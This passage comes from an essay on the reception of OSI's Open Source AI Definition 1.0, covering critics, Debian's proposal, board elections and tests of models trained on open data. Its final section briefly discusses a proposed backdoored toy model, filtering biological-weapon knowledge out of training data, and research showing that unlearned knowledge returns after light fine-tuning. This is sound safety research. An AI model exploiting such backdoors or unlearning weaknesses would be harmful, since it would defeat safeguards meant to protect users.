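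Callaway therefore judged the definition before its release. The first release candidate already covered data that others could obtain only for a fee. Version 1.0 kept that provision and still did not require developers to release their training data, so his objection also applies to the final text.

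## Since version 1.0: the reception and the later evidence

Callaway's LinkedIn post of October 2024 is his last known public statement on the definition. Other people argued for open training data after the release, and most of them had reached that position independently.

### Critics who reached the same conclusion

Bradley Kuhn is policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects. Three days after the release, Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the definition doesn't ensure that the public can reproduce "the scientific process of building these systems". He was less certain than Callaway about the remedy. He thought public, openly licensed training sets were ideal, but didn't yet know whether anything less could respect users' rights. He expected the question to take at least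 a decade to answer, and wanted OSI to reissue its definition as recommendations in the meantime.

Kuhn blamed the outcome on OSI's refusal to publish a definition that no existing system could meet. But a data requirement would not necessarily have excluded every existing system, since OLMo already met the AWS team's criteria.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded OSI, came closest to Callaway's reasoning. Cassel reports that Perens regards training data as source code. But Perens did not want a separate definition for AI. He thought OSI should have explained how to apply the existing definition to AI, and he feared companies would now write weaker definitions of their own.

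A year later Perens raised a problem for his own view. If an AI system remembers its conversations, he told FOSS Force (2025), an open source news site, its users become contributors, and many would rather keep what they said private. The clause that Ferraioli and Callaway proposed in May 2024 had the same problem, because it covered data used to "train and/or run the system", which could include stored conversations.

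The Free Software Foundation began work on its own criteria in May 2024. That October it said these criteria would require the raw training data and the scripts that process it to give users the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. It said a system trained on them would still be non-free, but using it might be excusable if it did a job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. Callaway had likewise wanted such systems to exist, but under another label.

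The Foundation doesn't rely on his premise, however. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, spoke in 2025 at FOSDEM, an annual open source conference in Brussels. She said in her slides that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code, but still concluded that training data should be free, so that users can retrain from scratch as well as continue training a finished model. This argument is stronger than Callaway's because it depends only on what users need and avoids the dispute over what counts as source. The Foundation hasn't softened its position since, and in April 2026 it included "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their computing, as the technology news site Slashdot reported.

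The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body that keeps a register of open technology for development, requires developers to release under open licences all the data they used to train, validate and test a system (Mirón Torres, 2025, *AI systems as digital public goods*). The Alliance wants outsiders to be able to hold developers to account and check that a system is safe.

The Alliance has since acknowledged that its rule reduces the number of systems that qualify and excludes some useful ones trained on sensitive data (Gimpel and Mirón Torres, *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, 2026). A report commissioned by the Asian Development Bank, a member of the Alliance, recommended describing degrees of openness instead of setting a threshold, and allowing controlled access to sensitive data. The Alliance is reviewing its data clause but doesn't want to relax it before better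 tools for governing data exist.

There is little sign that Callaway persuaded any of these critics. Kuhn's post doesn't mention him, and the Alliance convened its AI group in 2023, before the AWS proposal. Their agreement still supports his conclusion somewhat, because they reached it from different concerns. That support is weaker because nearly all of them come from organisations that already favoured strict rules about openness.

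### Keeping the term out of AI

Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, wrote in an October 2024 post quoted by Cassel that he didn't think the term "open source" could or should be applied to AI. Callaway and OSI both assume that it can. O'Grady's approach would protect the software definition without anyone having to decide which data developers must release. But lawmakers and companies were already using the term for AI, so declining to define it would have left its meaning up to them.

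Amanda Brock, who runs the British non-profit OpenUK, holds a similar view. She told FOSS Force that her organisation avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever it can. She would define openness separately for software, data and models, since each has its own rights and licences.

Brock also offered what may be the best evidence for Callaway's fear that a weak AI definition would damage the wider meaning of open source. She had seen a Meta-sponsored report that included its own definitions of both open source AI and open source software. She thought this "simply wouldn't be happening" without OSI's AI definition. That is hard to establish from one report, and companies were calling restricted models open source before OSI had defined open source AI. Perens made the more modest point that OSI had hoped to reduce open-washing, but its own anniversary report still described it as a problem.

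### The supporters and the board

At least 20 organisations had endorsed the definition by December 2024, including Mozilla, the Linux company SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, argued that the definition's data rule "goes further than what many proprietary or ostensibly Open Source models do". Her comparison and Callaway's are both accurate, but she compared the rule with what developers were then disclosing, while he compared it with what programmers must release. Some endorsers were cautious. In the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations*, Bloomberg supports OSI's "initial efforts to begin establishing a clearer definition".

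OSI board members took questions at All Things Open on 29 October 2024, the day after the release. About 30 people attended, according to Brockmeier's *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024). One was Nithya Ruff, who headed the open source office at AWS, Callaway's employer. She said people disagreed on some points and agreed on many, and asked how the community could move forward together.

Anne-Marie Scott replied that they should keep talking. She said some people found the definition too open and others too closed, and that they disagreed strongly. Pamela Chestek thought everyone agreed on the principles but disagreed about how to implement them, which was the part "that we know is going to change". Thierry Carrez said the aim was to repeat the success of open source software in AI, and that some critics had not made the "mind shift" from translating the old definition. Callaway's central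 disagreement is that he thinks open source software succeeded because of the conditions OSI dropped.

Carrez later argued that rebuilding models is not a practical goal for open source AI if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it. Readers of Brockmeier's report answered that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that few people had computers or compilers when free software began. Cost is also a poor reason for treating data differently from code, because the definition requires developers to release their complete training code even though it is of limited use to someone who can't afford to train a model.

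The board left room to change the definition. Sayeed Choudhury called it "stable" but not permanent. Kuhn doubted that OSI could tighten the definition, because systems that had qualified under version 1.0 would then lose the label.

### The attempts to overturn it

Kuhn had promised to run for OSI's board to get the definition repealed. In 2025 he ran with Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director. Repeal was the most significant of their four proposals, according to a petition quoted by FOSS Force (2025).

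After voting closed, OSI told candidates to sign its board agreement within 47 hours, before they knew the results. Kuhn (2025), in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, says this contradicted what OSI had told them earlier. OSI then left three candidates out of the tally because, according to its *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), two had not signed the current agreement and one had returned it late. According to the petition, the three were Kuhn, Fontana and Bentley Hensel.

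Because of the uncounted votes, nobody can say how much support repeal had. Winning would not have guaranteed repeal, since the two men would have held only two of about ten board seats. OSI held no election in spring 2026. LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* reports that OSI instead set up a working group on how it chooses directors, with recommendations due by September.

Debian's developers came closer to a formal decision on training data. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) contains a proposal by Mo Zhou that eight other developers seconded. Under it, a model released without its original training data or training program would fail the Debian Free Software Guidelines, even with a free licence. Debian could then not include the model in "main", the part of its archive that must be entirely free. According to a background note from Debian, such models may still comply with version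 1.0 of OSI's definition.

An appendix to the proposal, published by Debian, concedes that "nearly no existing AI model that is useful enough" could enter main under its terms. It calls this a temporary paradox, since the early free software developers could write their own programs but volunteers can't easily train large models.

Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, writing that the community was not ready to vote, that nobody had had time to prepare alternatives, and that developers wanted to know which existing packages the rule would affect (Zhou 2025, *withdrawing Proposal A*). So Debian neither accepted nor rejected OSI's approach, although Sam Johnston, a Debian developer and vocal critic of OSI, had told Cassel in 2024 that Debian had already rejected it.

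In August 2026, Debian voted on whether contributors could use AI tools in their work (*General Resolution*, 2026). The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits them, and it doesn't address whether Debian can distribute a model without its training data.

### OSI's position in 2026

By September 2026 many businesses were campaigning for open-weight models, and OSI was explaining why weights were not enough. In OSI's post, Steen-James writes that open source AI lets people exercise all four freedoms "without restriction", and that the Olmo study of memorising and forgetting was possible only because Olmo was open source AI.

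The example supports Callaway's position more than OSI's. The researchers used the full training dataset, which version 1.0 doesn't require developers to release. A model released with a detailed description of its data, instead of the data itself, could also qualify as open source AI without permitting the same study.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has begun to ask what should happen to the definition. It scheduled small invited discussions, called salons, in Raleigh on 21 October 2026 and in Barcelona on 27 October, and asked participants for their views on this question and on where they agreed and disagreed. The salons followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. OSI reported on the first meetings in a post on 10 November and in its newsletter the next day, *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026).

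### Can openly licensed data train a capable model?

OSI had predicted that AI trained only on open data would occupy a tiny niche, while Callaway wanted people to fund better datasets. Some datasets appeared quickly. Two weeks after version 1.0, the French company Pleias published more than 2 trillion tokens of text that it described as permissibly licensed. OSI's separate work on data governance led to a paper by Tarkowski (2025) in January 2025.

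The Common Pile provides a more direct test, because its creators also trained two models on it. The models, called Comma, each have 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as the first two generations of Meta's Llama at the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of text without limiting it to openly licensed work. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing earns 25%, the Comma model trained on 2 trillion tokens scored about 50% and Llama 2 about 46%. Comma was good at programming but weaker on tests of common sense, perhaps because government documents and research papers contain little everyday knowledge.

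Llama 2 was already two years old by then. Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, scores about 77% on MMLU. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Comma, so the difference reflects the amount of text as well as its licensing. But licensing also limits how much text is available. The Common Pile's creators had to repeat some sources many times to reach 2 trillion tokens, while a developer who ignores licences has far more text to choose from.

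Models with downloadable training data have come closer in performance to the best open-weight models. In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text. Ai2 reported that the model had narrowed the gap with Qwen3 32B while training on about a sixth as much text. But most of that text came from the web, and the dataset's open licence covers only the collection, not the individual texts in it.

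| Model | Training text, in tokens | Can others download the text? | Are the individual texts openly licensed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 2 trillion | Yes | Yes, or in the public domain |
| Olmo 3 | About 6 trillion | Yes | Mostly not |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | No | Alibaba hasn't disclosed the dataset |

Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, is a compromise. Its developers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of public text. They removed pages whose owners had since barred AI crawlers, even from copies made before the owners objected. This respects the owners' later wishes, but the remaining pages are not necessarily openly licensed.

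Callaway was therefore right that investment could produce usable open datasets, and OSI was too pessimistic if "tiny" meant that nothing useful would qualify. How much a data requirement would restrict open source AI depends heavily on its wording. Strong models already qualify if developers must let others download the data, but the published results are much weaker if every document needs an open licence, as the AWS clause may have intended.

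### Can fine-tuning replace retraining?

When Zhou withdrew the Debian proposal, he suggested a test. He planned to train a toy model with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer. He would then ask anyone who regarded weights as the preferred form for modification to repair the model by changing its weights. He argued that users may not know a fault exists, and that Debian would pass the fault on to everyone who installed the model.

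Larger experiments have compared ways of removing a model's knowledge of a known topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data for only some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant text.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They were more than ten times as resistant as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities, but it didn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt.

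Most users don't need a model to withstand an attacker who wants the knowledge back. In the dosage example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on correct doses has no reason to restore the wrong ones. But suppressed knowledge can also return by accident. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) reports that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples recovered most of the knowledge that a leading unlearning method had supposedly removed. A hospital that later adapted its corrected model to another task might therefore want to check the doses again.

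Better methods may reduce the advantage of retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that suppresses knowledge in a model, then trains a partly scrambled copy to imitate the model's answers. In tests, the copy resisted relearning that knowledge as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computation. The method takes much more work than ordinary fine-tuning, but the result suggests that removing knowledge durably may not always require the original dataset.

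None of these experiments shows that users need the developer's exact copy of the data. Someone who wants a model trained without any material on a whole subject could filter a rebuilt dataset and train on that. OSI's data information should make this possible. The original copy matters more for hidden or isolated faults, like the one in the dosage example.
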